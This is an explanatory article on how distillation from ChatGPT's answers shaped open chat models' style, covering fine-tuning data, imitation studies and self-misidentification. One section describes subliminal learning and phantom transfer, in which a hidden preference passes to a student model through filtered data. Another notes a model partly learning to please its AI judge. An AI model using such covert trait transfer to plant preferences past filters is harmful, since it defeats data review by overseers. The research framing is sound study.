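# How Training on ChatGPT's Answers Spread Its Style to Open Language Models

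## How ChatGPT's answers became training data for open models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By March 2023, university groups and small companies were training chat models on text that OpenAI's models had generated. They started from open models, whose weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) anyone could download, and they published much of the data they collected so that later developers could reuse it. Besides learning to answer questions, the new models picked up ChatGPT's phrasing and formatting, and some identified themselves as ChatGPT.

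### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Because it continues documents, it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since the web has many pages of both kinds. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) found that plain GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, usually responded to an instruction with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point.

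Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns such a model into something that answers. The developer collects prompts with good answers and continues the training on those. The objective hardly changes, as the loss function shows in Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve fine-tuning datasets:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j \in A} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

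Here $t_j$ is the $j$th token of the conversation, $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $A$ is the set of token positions in the assistant's answers. The model receives the prompt as input, but the sum includes only its predictions of the answer tokens. Those tokens all have equal weight, whether they belong to a date or a polite opening phrase, so a student that fits the data well will fit both the content of the answers and their wording.

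Preference optimization usually comes next. Judges compare answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the answers they prefer. OpenAI paid people to write example answers for the first stage and to rank the model's answers for the second. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) write in *Zephyr* that collecting human feedback at scale is often enormously expensive.

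In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, writes the answers in place of those people, and the student trains on them. The developer draws an answer $y$ from the teacher $\pi_T(\cdot \mid x)$ for each prompt $x$, then adjusts the student $\pi$ to maximize the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the collection, which is the same objective as in SFT. This kind of distillation requires only the teacher's text, not its weights, and OpenAI sold text through its API, the interface through which other people's programs can query a model. In December 2022, a thousand tokens from the largest GPT-3 cost two cents. OpenAI had already paid for the human labour behind its assistants, so a buyer of their answers got a good part of the benefit of that labour for the price of the tokens.

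### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

The method predates attempts to copy ChatGPT. In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 generated its own training data. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. In every round, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3. It listed them as Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", and GPT-3 continued from Task 9. This suits a base model well because it only has to continue a list. Given a second prompt, GPT-3 identified which of the new tasks were classification tasks. For most tasks, it then wrote an input followed by an output. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first, because writing the input first tended to produce inputs that fit only one label. For example, when the task was to spot grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical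 sentences.

The program added a new instruction to the pool only if its word overlap with every earlier one, measured by ROUGE-L, was below 0.7. It also discarded duplicates and tasks about images or graphs. Generating the final 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples cost about $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on them cost another $338. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and judged only 58% of the outputs correct and acceptable. Even so, fine-tuning raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just below the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations.

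The teacher and student were the same model, so the student could not pick up another model's style. In a side experiment in the same paper, Wang, Kordi and colleagues introduced another model's style by having text-davinci-003 rewrite all the outputs and fine-tuning GPT-3 on the new version. At the time, text-davinci-003 was the best general-purpose instruction-following model they could get from OpenAI. Human raters scored the resulting model 10% better than the one trained on the original outputs.

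*Alpaca*, a Stanford project announced on 13 March, turned that side experiment into a full recipe (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). Starting from the 175 seeds, the team had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers, then used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of base models, to researchers. According to a copy of the project's code notes on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, the team asked for 20 instructions per request to save money. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and training took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. The programmer Simon Willison, who had publicly wondered how hard and expensive it would be to make LLaMA follow instructions, took this as his answer. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times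 and text-davinci-003 won 89, though the students warned that the test was small and narrow.

Alpaca, the first famous open model trained on an OpenAI model's answers, got its style from text-davinci-003, although people often describe it as a copy of ChatGPT. OpenAI offered text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT as separate models, and they wrote differently. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and they traced this to the shorter outputs of text-davinci-003.

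### Conversations with ChatGPT

ChatGPT's own answers entered the open datasets within days. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Nomic AI collected about a million answers between 20 and 26 March from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the API version of the model behind ChatGPT. Nomic kept 437,605 of them and used these to train a small set of added weights on top of LLaMA 7B. Including failed attempts, it paid roughly $800 for processors and $500 to OpenAI. One training run of the final model cost about $100.

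Others got ChatGPT's answers without paying OpenAI. ShareGPT was a website where people could post their conversations with ChatGPT for others to read. The conversations contained real users' prompts, including their follow-up questions and changes of mind, along with ChatGPT's answers. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes about 90,000 such conversations scraped through the site's API before it closed.

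The best-known model trained on ShareGPT conversations is Vicuna. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), published on 30 March, describes how a group of researchers from Berkeley and other universities fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 of these conversations. Training took a day on eight processors and cost around $300. The group converted the pages from HTML back to markdown, the plain-text notation in which asterisks mark bold type and a number with a full stop begins a list item. This mattered for style because it turned ChatGPT's formatting into ordinary characters, which the model had to predict like any others. LMSYS reported that Vicuna's answers were more detailed and better structured than Alpaca's, and listed as one limitation that the model might not identify itself accurately. The group never released the dataset. Others rebuilt it from public copies, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues used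 one of these.

UltraChat also removed the human users. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and one as the assistant. For the general-knowledge data, ChatGPT first proposed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then ten questions on every subtopic and ten more based on each of those questions. Other parts of the data covered writing tasks and work on existing web texts. The copy playing the user tended to slip into the assistant's role, so the researchers gave it personalities to play. UltraChat contained 1,468,352 dialogues averaging 1,467 tokens, compared with 91 for an Alpaca example. The student model was again LLaMA 13B, which the researchers trained on 128 processors at a cost they do not report.

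By the autumn, OpenAI's models were supplying the preference stage too. The Zephyr team at Hugging Face started from Mistral 7B, a newer base model, and fine-tuned it on part of UltraChat. They then turned to UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each from various models, all scored by GPT-4. For each prompt $x$ they took the best-scored answer as $y_w$ and a random one of the other three as $y_l$, and trained the model to maximize the average of

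$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model as it stood after fine-tuning, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may move from the old one. The expression grows as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Many of the answers at this stage came from models outside OpenAI, but the taste was GPT-4's. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test conversations, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Meta's ten times larger Llama 2 chat model 6.86. GPT-4 marks that test as well, so the figure partly measures how well Zephyr had learned to please its own judge.

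### The habits in the data

The table below breaks up a short, invented answer to someone who asked whether to repot a houseplant in winter. The left column contains the whole answer, in order from top to bottom.

| Text of the answer | Habit |
|---|---|
| Certainly! Repotting a houseplant in winter is a common concern for plant owners. | Opening formula, which welcomes the request and restates it |
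| As an AI language model, I don't have personal experience with plants, but here are some factors to consider: | Self-description as an AI, joined to a disclaimer |
| 1. **Growth:** Most houseplants grow slowly in winter and take longer to recover. 2. **Roots:** A plant with crowded roots may not be able to wait. 3. **Light:** Short days slow new root growth. | Numbered list with bold labels |
| However, it's important to note that every plant is different. | Hedge |
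| In conclusion, you can repot in winter if you have to, but spring is usually better. | Closing summary |

A person who keeps plants would probably have written only the last row. Real entries are similar to the invented one. The first item in Hugging Face's viewer for UltraChat is a question about how cross training can benefit runners, swimmers and weightlifters. The answer rephrases the question as a statement ending "in the following ways", then starts a numbered list whose first item is labeled "Reduces the risk of injury", followed by a colon.

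The people who built these datasets noticed some of ChatGPT's habits and tried to remove them. Anand and colleagues call the phrase "As an AI Language Model, I cannot..." infamous, and they cut every group of examples in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had refused to answer. They also cut malformed and very short answers, and dropped one whole source of prompts because many of its questions had produced one-word answers. Whatever its purpose, removing short answers pushes the data towards ChatGPT's longer style. LMSYS removed "inappropriate or low-quality" conversations and gave no further detail. Ding and colleagues deleted "Thank you" and the "You're welcome" that followed, to make the simulated users more realistic.

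None of this removed the disclaimers from UltraChat. When Tunstall and colleagues first trained on the full set, their model began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They applied several filters, for helpfulness as well as for such phrases, which left about 200,000 of the 1.47 million dialogues. The disclaimer makes some sense in a reply about feelings or memories, but the model had learned to open other answers with it too.

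These teams mostly filtered out content that hindered users. None of them describes a filter for numbered lists, hedges or closing summaries, and they had no obvious reason to write one, since they wanted well-organized answers from the teacher. The datasets also stayed in use. *Nile-Chat* (2025), a paper on models for Egyptian Arabic, still lists ShareGPT among its instruction data, while *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a filter against mentions of other model developers.

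### Terms of use and human-written data

OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research partly for this reason, and also because LLaMA had a non-commercial licence and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. LMSYS likewise limited its Vicuna demo to non-commercial use and cited OpenAI's terms. Nomic found strong demand for a model that businesses could use, and repeated its training on GPT-J, an older base model with a commercial licence. This removed Meta's restriction, but the training data still included answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

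Some datasets did not have this problem. For Dolly, employees of the software company Databricks wrote 15,011 prompts and answers from scratch. Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant conversations, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues used 34,795 of them. They fine-tuned the same LLaMA 13B model separately on each of these datasets and each machine-written one, so the results can be compared. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answer to that of text-davinci-003.

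| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) | Win rate, GPT-4 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 15,011 | 91 | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant | People | 34,795 | 213 | 58.1% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 29 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 65 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca (Alpaca's prompts, new answers) | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 162 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT, long conversations split up | Various models, chiefly ChatGPT | 168,864 | 358 | 70.5% |

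Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant data, and it came close to GPT4-Alpaca with fewer examples, so human writing was not in itself a disadvantage. The win rate follows the length of the answers more closely than who wrote them. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences correlated strongly with the number of different tokens a model produced, and they suspected that GPT-4 was a biased judge. A developer in 2023 who selected training data by this kind of score would have chosen ShareGPT, which was also free and far larger than anything volunteers had written. Separately, by the time Zephyr appeared, a Berkeley study of imitation models had already cast doubt on whether models trained this way gained ChatGPT's abilities along with its style.

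## Fine-tuning experiments: what a model takes from another model's answers

A student model learns ChatGPT's phrasing well before its knowledge, even though supervised fine-tuning gives every token of an answer equal weight. The loss function explains much of this difference.

### Why phrasing comes before facts

Suppose that at some point in its answers the teacher chooses the next token $v$ with probability $q(v)$, while the student gives that token a probability of $p(v)$. Over many examples, the student's average loss at that point is the cross-entropy

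$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the teacher's choice is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they match. Training the student can reduce the divergence but cannot change the entropy.

Take an invented set of 1,000 answers, of which 600 begin with "Certainly". The base model gives that word a probability of 0.01 as the first token, so each of the 600 costs $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the cost of each falls to 0.51. The other 400 answers become slightly more expensive, because all other openings now share a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.99. The net saving is

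$$1000 \times \left(0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.01} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.99}\right) \approx 2094$$

Suppose one of the 1,000 answers gives 1931 as the year a certain bridge opened, and the base model had also given that year a probability of 0.01. Learning the date lowers the total loss by at most 4.61, because the date appears in only one answer. The set may contain thousands of such facts, and together they may add more to the loss than the 600 openings do. But each fact needs its own adjustment to the weights, learned from a single example. The openings all push the same few probabilities in the same direction, and the adjustment carries over to prompts the student has never seen.

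The student can also reduce its loss on the bridge example without learning the date, just by assigning a higher probability to a year coming next. This is also a habit of style, and an unfortunate one, because the student will then state a year whether or not it has learned the right one.

### The Berkeley study

By May 2023 several groups had reported that their imitation models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own series of imitators. They published a revised version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, at a conference in 2024.

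Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, varying the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a corpus built to compare ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the 13B model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers write that the quality surprised them at first. They then tested the models on four standard benchmarks, covering exam questions in many subjects, factual questions, programming and school mathematics. Training on more imitation data improved none of the scores and lowered some. On Natural Questions,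 a test of factual knowledge, the 13B base model answered 20% of the questions correctly, the version trained on ChatGPT's answers 15%, and ChatGPT 31%.

One pair of answers in the paper shows how both results can be true. ChatGPT and the student were both asked how actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. Each answer has an introductory paragraph, a numbered list of differences and a last paragraph that begins with "Overall". ChatGPT's list is mostly correct, while the student's is wrong throughout. A crowd worker who does not know the subject can judge the answers by little except their layout and confident tone. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings.

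Gudibande and colleagues measured style by comparing the 13B student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also sampled a second ChatGPT answer to each prompt, which gives a rough ceiling on how closely the student could match ChatGPT's style.

| Measure | LLaMA base | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
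| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, GPT-4 judging | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The model fully matched ChatGPT's tone after 20 million tokens of training data. By then, word overlap had risen about 70% of the way to the ceiling, and seven times as much data added only two points. The model took longer to learn when to write a list, perhaps because that depends on the question, but it nearly matched ChatGPT by the end. The base model's low starting figures exaggerate the change somewhat, because LLaMA often failed to follow the instruction at all before fine-tuning.

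Narrower data gave a different result. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 examples resembling Natural Questions, and training on these alone raised the 13B model's score from 20% to 27%. The examples probably taught the model to give what it already knew in the form the test required, since so few were unlikely to contain the answers to the test questions. The researchers likewise see fine-tuning as a lightweight way to extract knowledge a model acquired earlier. They add that imitating a more knowledgeable model may do harm, because it trains the student to guess.

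The paper's first version called imitation a false promise and said that only better base models or an "unwieldy amount" of imitation data could close the gap with ChatGPT. The milder revision acknowledges that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but still concludes that more data of the same kind will not close the gap.

Later work on reasoning achieved more than either version allowed for. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1, most of which included the working before the answer. The students became far better at competition mathematics than ordinary chat models of their size, without any reinforcement learning of their own. Compared with the 2023 experiments, the base models were stronger, the data concentrated on problems with checkable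 answers, and the students were trained to predict the intermediate steps, which chat transcripts mostly leave out. The Berkeley result still holds for general conversation and weak base models, which is what it tested, but DeepSeek's results weaken its broader pessimism about distillation.

### One teacher or two

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares students with one another, whereas the Berkeley measures compare a student with its teacher. The paper uses a classifier, also applied to released models, that predicts which of two models wrote a given answer, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

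In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two base models from different companies, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues from UltraChat. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. In a second experiment, they trained two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5 7B, on different answers to UltraChat's prompts. One copy learned from the answers of Llama's official chat version, and the other from those of Gemma's. The classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

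Together, the experiments come close to a crossed design, in which pretraining and teacher vary separately. When two models from different companies, pretrained on different data, were fine-tuned on the same teacher's answers, a classifier could tell them apart with only 59.8% accuracy, which is still above chance. Sharing the same pretraining did not keep two models alike when their teachers differed. At least for the features such a classifier picks up, the fine-tuning text matters much more than the underlying model.

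Each experiment involves only one pair of models. The classifier also learned to separate the two Qwen students from each other, which does not by itself show that each resembles its own teacher. Training a classifier on the answers of Llama and Gemma and then running it on the students would test that directly. Sun and colleagues do not report such a test. They infer the resemblance from the separation, which is a natural inference given the Berkeley figures.

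### How much fine-tuning changes

If a model picks up another model's style this readily, style may be most of what fine-tuning teaches, whoever writes the answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *LIMA* as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (here, the training that makes it an assistant) teaches it which format to use with people, out of the many it already knows.

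If so, a small number of examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000. They took 750 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a creative-writing forum on Reddit, took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They varied the prompts as much as they could and kept the answers uniform in style. For instance, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short or in the first person. Many of the answers they wrote begin by acknowledging the question.

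Crowd workers judged LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, the model whose answers Alpaca was trained on, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a 65B version of Alpaca, which was trained on 52 times as many examples. Some smaller trials are more relevant to style. At first the model could not reliably structure an answer as instructed, such as by writing a summary in bullet points. After the researchers added six training examples with formatting constraints, it could write a marketing plan under five given headings, although none of the examples was a marketing plan. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent turns in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%.

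*LIMA* infers the hypothesis from how little fine-tuning data was needed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at individual tokens instead. They had a fine-tuned model write an answer by choosing its most probable token at each step. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and answer so far, and recorded where it ranked the chosen token. A token is unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

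For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The researchers reported that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted in three pairs of models, including Llama 2 and a later version of Vicuna, the model trained on ShareGPT conversations. The tokens that shifted most often were similar in all three pairs and included "However", "cannot", "Here", "To", "Thank" (as in thanking the user for the question) and "Rem" (the first piece of the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder). Content words mostly did not shift. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first after the text "Thank you for asking! The". Shifts became rarer as an answer went on.

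This is roughly what the cross-entropy account predicts, and the Vicuna comparison extends the result to a model trained on ChatGPT's answers. Lin and colleagues also applied the finding by giving base models a fixed prompt with three worked examples in an assistant's style, without any fine-tuning. Each example affirms the question, lists the points in detail, and finishes with a summary. In their evaluation, strong base models prompted this way matched or surpassed the official chat versions.

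Both papers leave room to doubt that the effect of fine-tuning is "superficial". The token comparison has the base model continue the fine-tuned model's own text, so by the twentieth token the base model already has the start of a well-organized answer to follow. Given only the question, it might have written more questions. Counting tokens also treats all shifts as equal, although a single early one, such as from "Sure" to "Sorry", can determine the rest of the answer.

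*LIMA* relies on preferences, the kind of evidence that misled the Berkeley team about their own models. Zhou and colleagues also report that sixteen times more data brought no gain in quality. They had ChatGPT grade those answers on a scale from 1 to 6, and the instructions reserve the top mark for answers made easier to read by "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". A model that had already learned this layout could hardly improve much on such a scale, whatever else it learned. In 2024, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx revisited the question using benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and found that scores in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples. In mathematics, the model learned the style of a solution from a handful of examples, but most of its improvement came with further examples.

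The evidence supports only a narrower version of the hypothesis. A few examples are enough to teach a model a format, and most of the visible difference between a base model and a chat model is in such formats, but teaching a skill takes more data.

### Traits that are not visible in the text

The features discussed so far are all ones a reader could find in the teacher's answers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

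*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses the standard subliminal learning set-up. A teacher model receives a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining outputs without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

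Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, offer an explanation that starts from the same loss. Let $r$ be the teacher's response to a prompt $p$ under the biased instruction $s_b$, and let $s_n$ be a neutral instruction. Then, on average over the teacher's responses,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(r \mid s_b, p) - \log P(r \mid s_n, p)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s_b, p)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s_n, p)\big) \geq 0$$

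On average, the numbers are slightly more probable for a model with the owl instruction than for one without it. A student that starts with the same weights assigns them the same probabilities, so it can lower its loss by moving towards the state the instruction would have put it in, which also gives it a preference for owls. Any single sequence has only a slight effect. Liu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between the gap in a sequence's probability with and without the instruction and the sequence's immediate effect on the student. When they sorted the sequences by this gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the gap's correlation with the accumulated change was 0.77 to 0.85.

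If this explanation is right, a student with different weights should gain little, because the numbers do not have the same associations in another network. Liu and colleagues tested three models in every combination, training each student on the 10,000 sequences with the largest gap as calculated with that student. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the owl.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
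|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Before any training, Qwen and Llama named the owl about 1% of the time, so almost none of the preference passed from one model to another. With far more data, a small part of a preference does pass between models. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen students chose the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama students chose it in a few percent, up from none in 1,000.

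Other groups have disagreed about how robust the effect is even within one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, linked it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues saw the strongest transfer at middling ranks and none when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues traced the middling peak to using one learning rate for all ranks. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1, where 87% of answers named the cat, and fell steadily as the rank increased. Full fine-tuning on the same 25,800 sequences gave 3%, but full fine-tuning on 500,000 transferred the preference strongly. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal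 Steering*, also found that LoRA is unnecessary. They set their teachers' bias by altering internal activations rather than by giving an instruction.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context, and this finding has held up better. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same system prompt, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers, but with Qwen's usual prompt it did so in only 0.9%, less often than before training. Feng and colleagues' correction doesn't affect this finding, because they kept the system prompt the same in training and testing.

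Ordinary answers, like number sequences, can carry hidden traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions from Alpaca. A student model fine-tuned on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The researchers present this as strengthening an ability the student already had. Still, the improvement goes beyond style, and no one reading the answers would expect it.

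Preferences can even pass between model families when the data is prose. In an effect known as phantom transfer, teachers with a preference for, say, Catholicism answer ordinary instructions, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to it. Students from other families still pick up the preference. Much of it may still be visible in the filtered answers. Feng and colleagues searched one such dataset for words like "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" and found them in about one answer in 200. When they regenerated the data and used a stricter filter, their rank-1 students showed the preference about half as often.

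This suggests that the hidden channel played at most a small part in the models of 2023. ChatGPT and LLaMA had different weights, so whatever LLaMA's descendants took from ChatGPT probably came from its visible words. The hidden channel could matter more when a company trains a new model on the answers of an earlier one built on the same base.

### Commercial models

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the training data and then examined the result. An outsider studying a commercial model has only the result, and inferring the training data from it is much less reliable. Sun and colleagues showed that a shared teacher is enough to make two models hard to tell apart, but two models that write alike did not necessarily have a shared teacher.

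*LIMA* describes a model that writes much like ChatGPT without having been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Asked how to help a bright six-year-old make friends, the model opens with "That's great that your daughter is so smart!", announces a few ideas, lists them with a short heading for each, and closes with the most important thing to remember. The 2023 ChatGPT datasets show the same habits. The researchers trained the model on text they had chosen and written to suit their idea of a helpful assistant. Companies that pay people to write and rank answers give them guidelines based on a similar idea, and could arrive at a similar style independently.

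The absence of a teacher's style would be just as hard to interpret. These students were tested right after fine-tuning, whereas a commercial model usually then goes through preference optimization and reinforcement learning, which may hide what it learned earlier. In most of the experiments, the teacher's text also made up all the fine-tuning data. A company might mix a small amount of it into a much larger collection, and Feng and colleagues found that mixing clean answers into phantom-transfer data weakened the effect. None of these experiments measured how much of ChatGPT's phrasing would survive if its answers made up one percent of the data.

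## Models that say they are ChatGPT or Claude, and what training records show

Outsiders who cannot see a company's training data can ask its model who made it. Sometimes the model names a competitor, and since 2023 people have often taken this as a sign that the developer trained on the competitor's text. The inference has some basis, because a model trained on another model's answers does pick up that model's stock phrases, and Vicuna's developers warned from the start that their model might misidentify itself.

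### From Grok to Kimi K3

In December 2023 a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to modify some malware. Grok refused, citing OpenAI's use case policy. It had reproduced a stock refusal that named OpenAI, but it had not claimed to be ChatGPT. Igor Babuschkin, then an engineer at xAI, explained that the web is full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally picked up some of it while collecting training data. He added that xAI had used no OpenAI code.

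*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects similar cases. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and when a user asked about its API, it gave a link to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed widely used datasets that contain such links. When asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu. Google had little to gain from training on Baidu's answers, so the claim more likely came from Chinese web text.

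DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 at the end of December 2024, and users soon posted conversations in which it said it was ChatGPT. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from early 2026, V3 gave another model's name in 16% of its responses, and the later V3.2 Speciale did so in 77%.

In the same survey, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, said it was Anthropic's assistant Claude in reply to "hi". Users reported similar answers from GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, in June 2026 and from Moonshot's new Kimi K3 in July. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Berczi and Kim (2026) asked both models about their identity with an empty system prompt. GLM 5.2 named itself correctly all ten times. On 17 July, Kimi K3 said it was Kimi six times and Claude four times.

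With only ten answers, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 17% and 69%. Berczi and Kim could not narrow it down, because the behaviour had gone by 20 July. K3 then gave its own name ten times out of ten and never claimed to be Claude in 40 further answers. If the rate had still been 40%, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would have been 0.6%. The two researchers suspect that Moonshot changed something on its servers, and a hidden line telling the model its name might have been enough.

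Berczi and Kim also cite a parallel study by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to a single phrasing of the question. His comparison models, from the Qwen and GPT families, never claimed to be Claude in 48 answers each.

### How often models give a wrong name

Li and colleagues tested 27 models and found that seven (25.93%) confused their identity. In the early-2026 survey of 102 models, more than a third named another model at least once. Later that year, *Who do LLMs self identify as* surveyed 190 models and put the share at about 60%.

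These figures look like a rising trend, but the number of questions rose as well. The last survey put eight short questions to each model in eight languages and sampled every answer five times, which makes 320 answers. A model that gave a wrong name in only 0.3% of its answers would still do so at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.997^{320} \approx 0.62$$

if the answers were independent. The median model in fact gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers. Over all models the figure was about 8%, so a minority of models produced most of the wrong names.

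Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. When Kimi K2 and two of its successors misnamed themselves, they chose Claude 95% to 100% of the time. The Instruct versions of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, were similarly consistent in choosing ChatGPT. A little-known model called Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen different names. Perceptron seems never to have learned a name, but Kimi consistently falls back on Claude, which needs a more specific explanation.

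Whether a model gives the wrong name depends heavily on the language. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong name only in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave no wrong names in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish. A wrong name doesn't prove distillation, since that would mean Anthropic had trained Claude on DeepSeek's answers. A more likely explanation is that developers teach a model its name mainly in the languages they care most about, and that in other languages the model gives the name of whichever assistant is most common in text of that language.

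### Hallucination and copying

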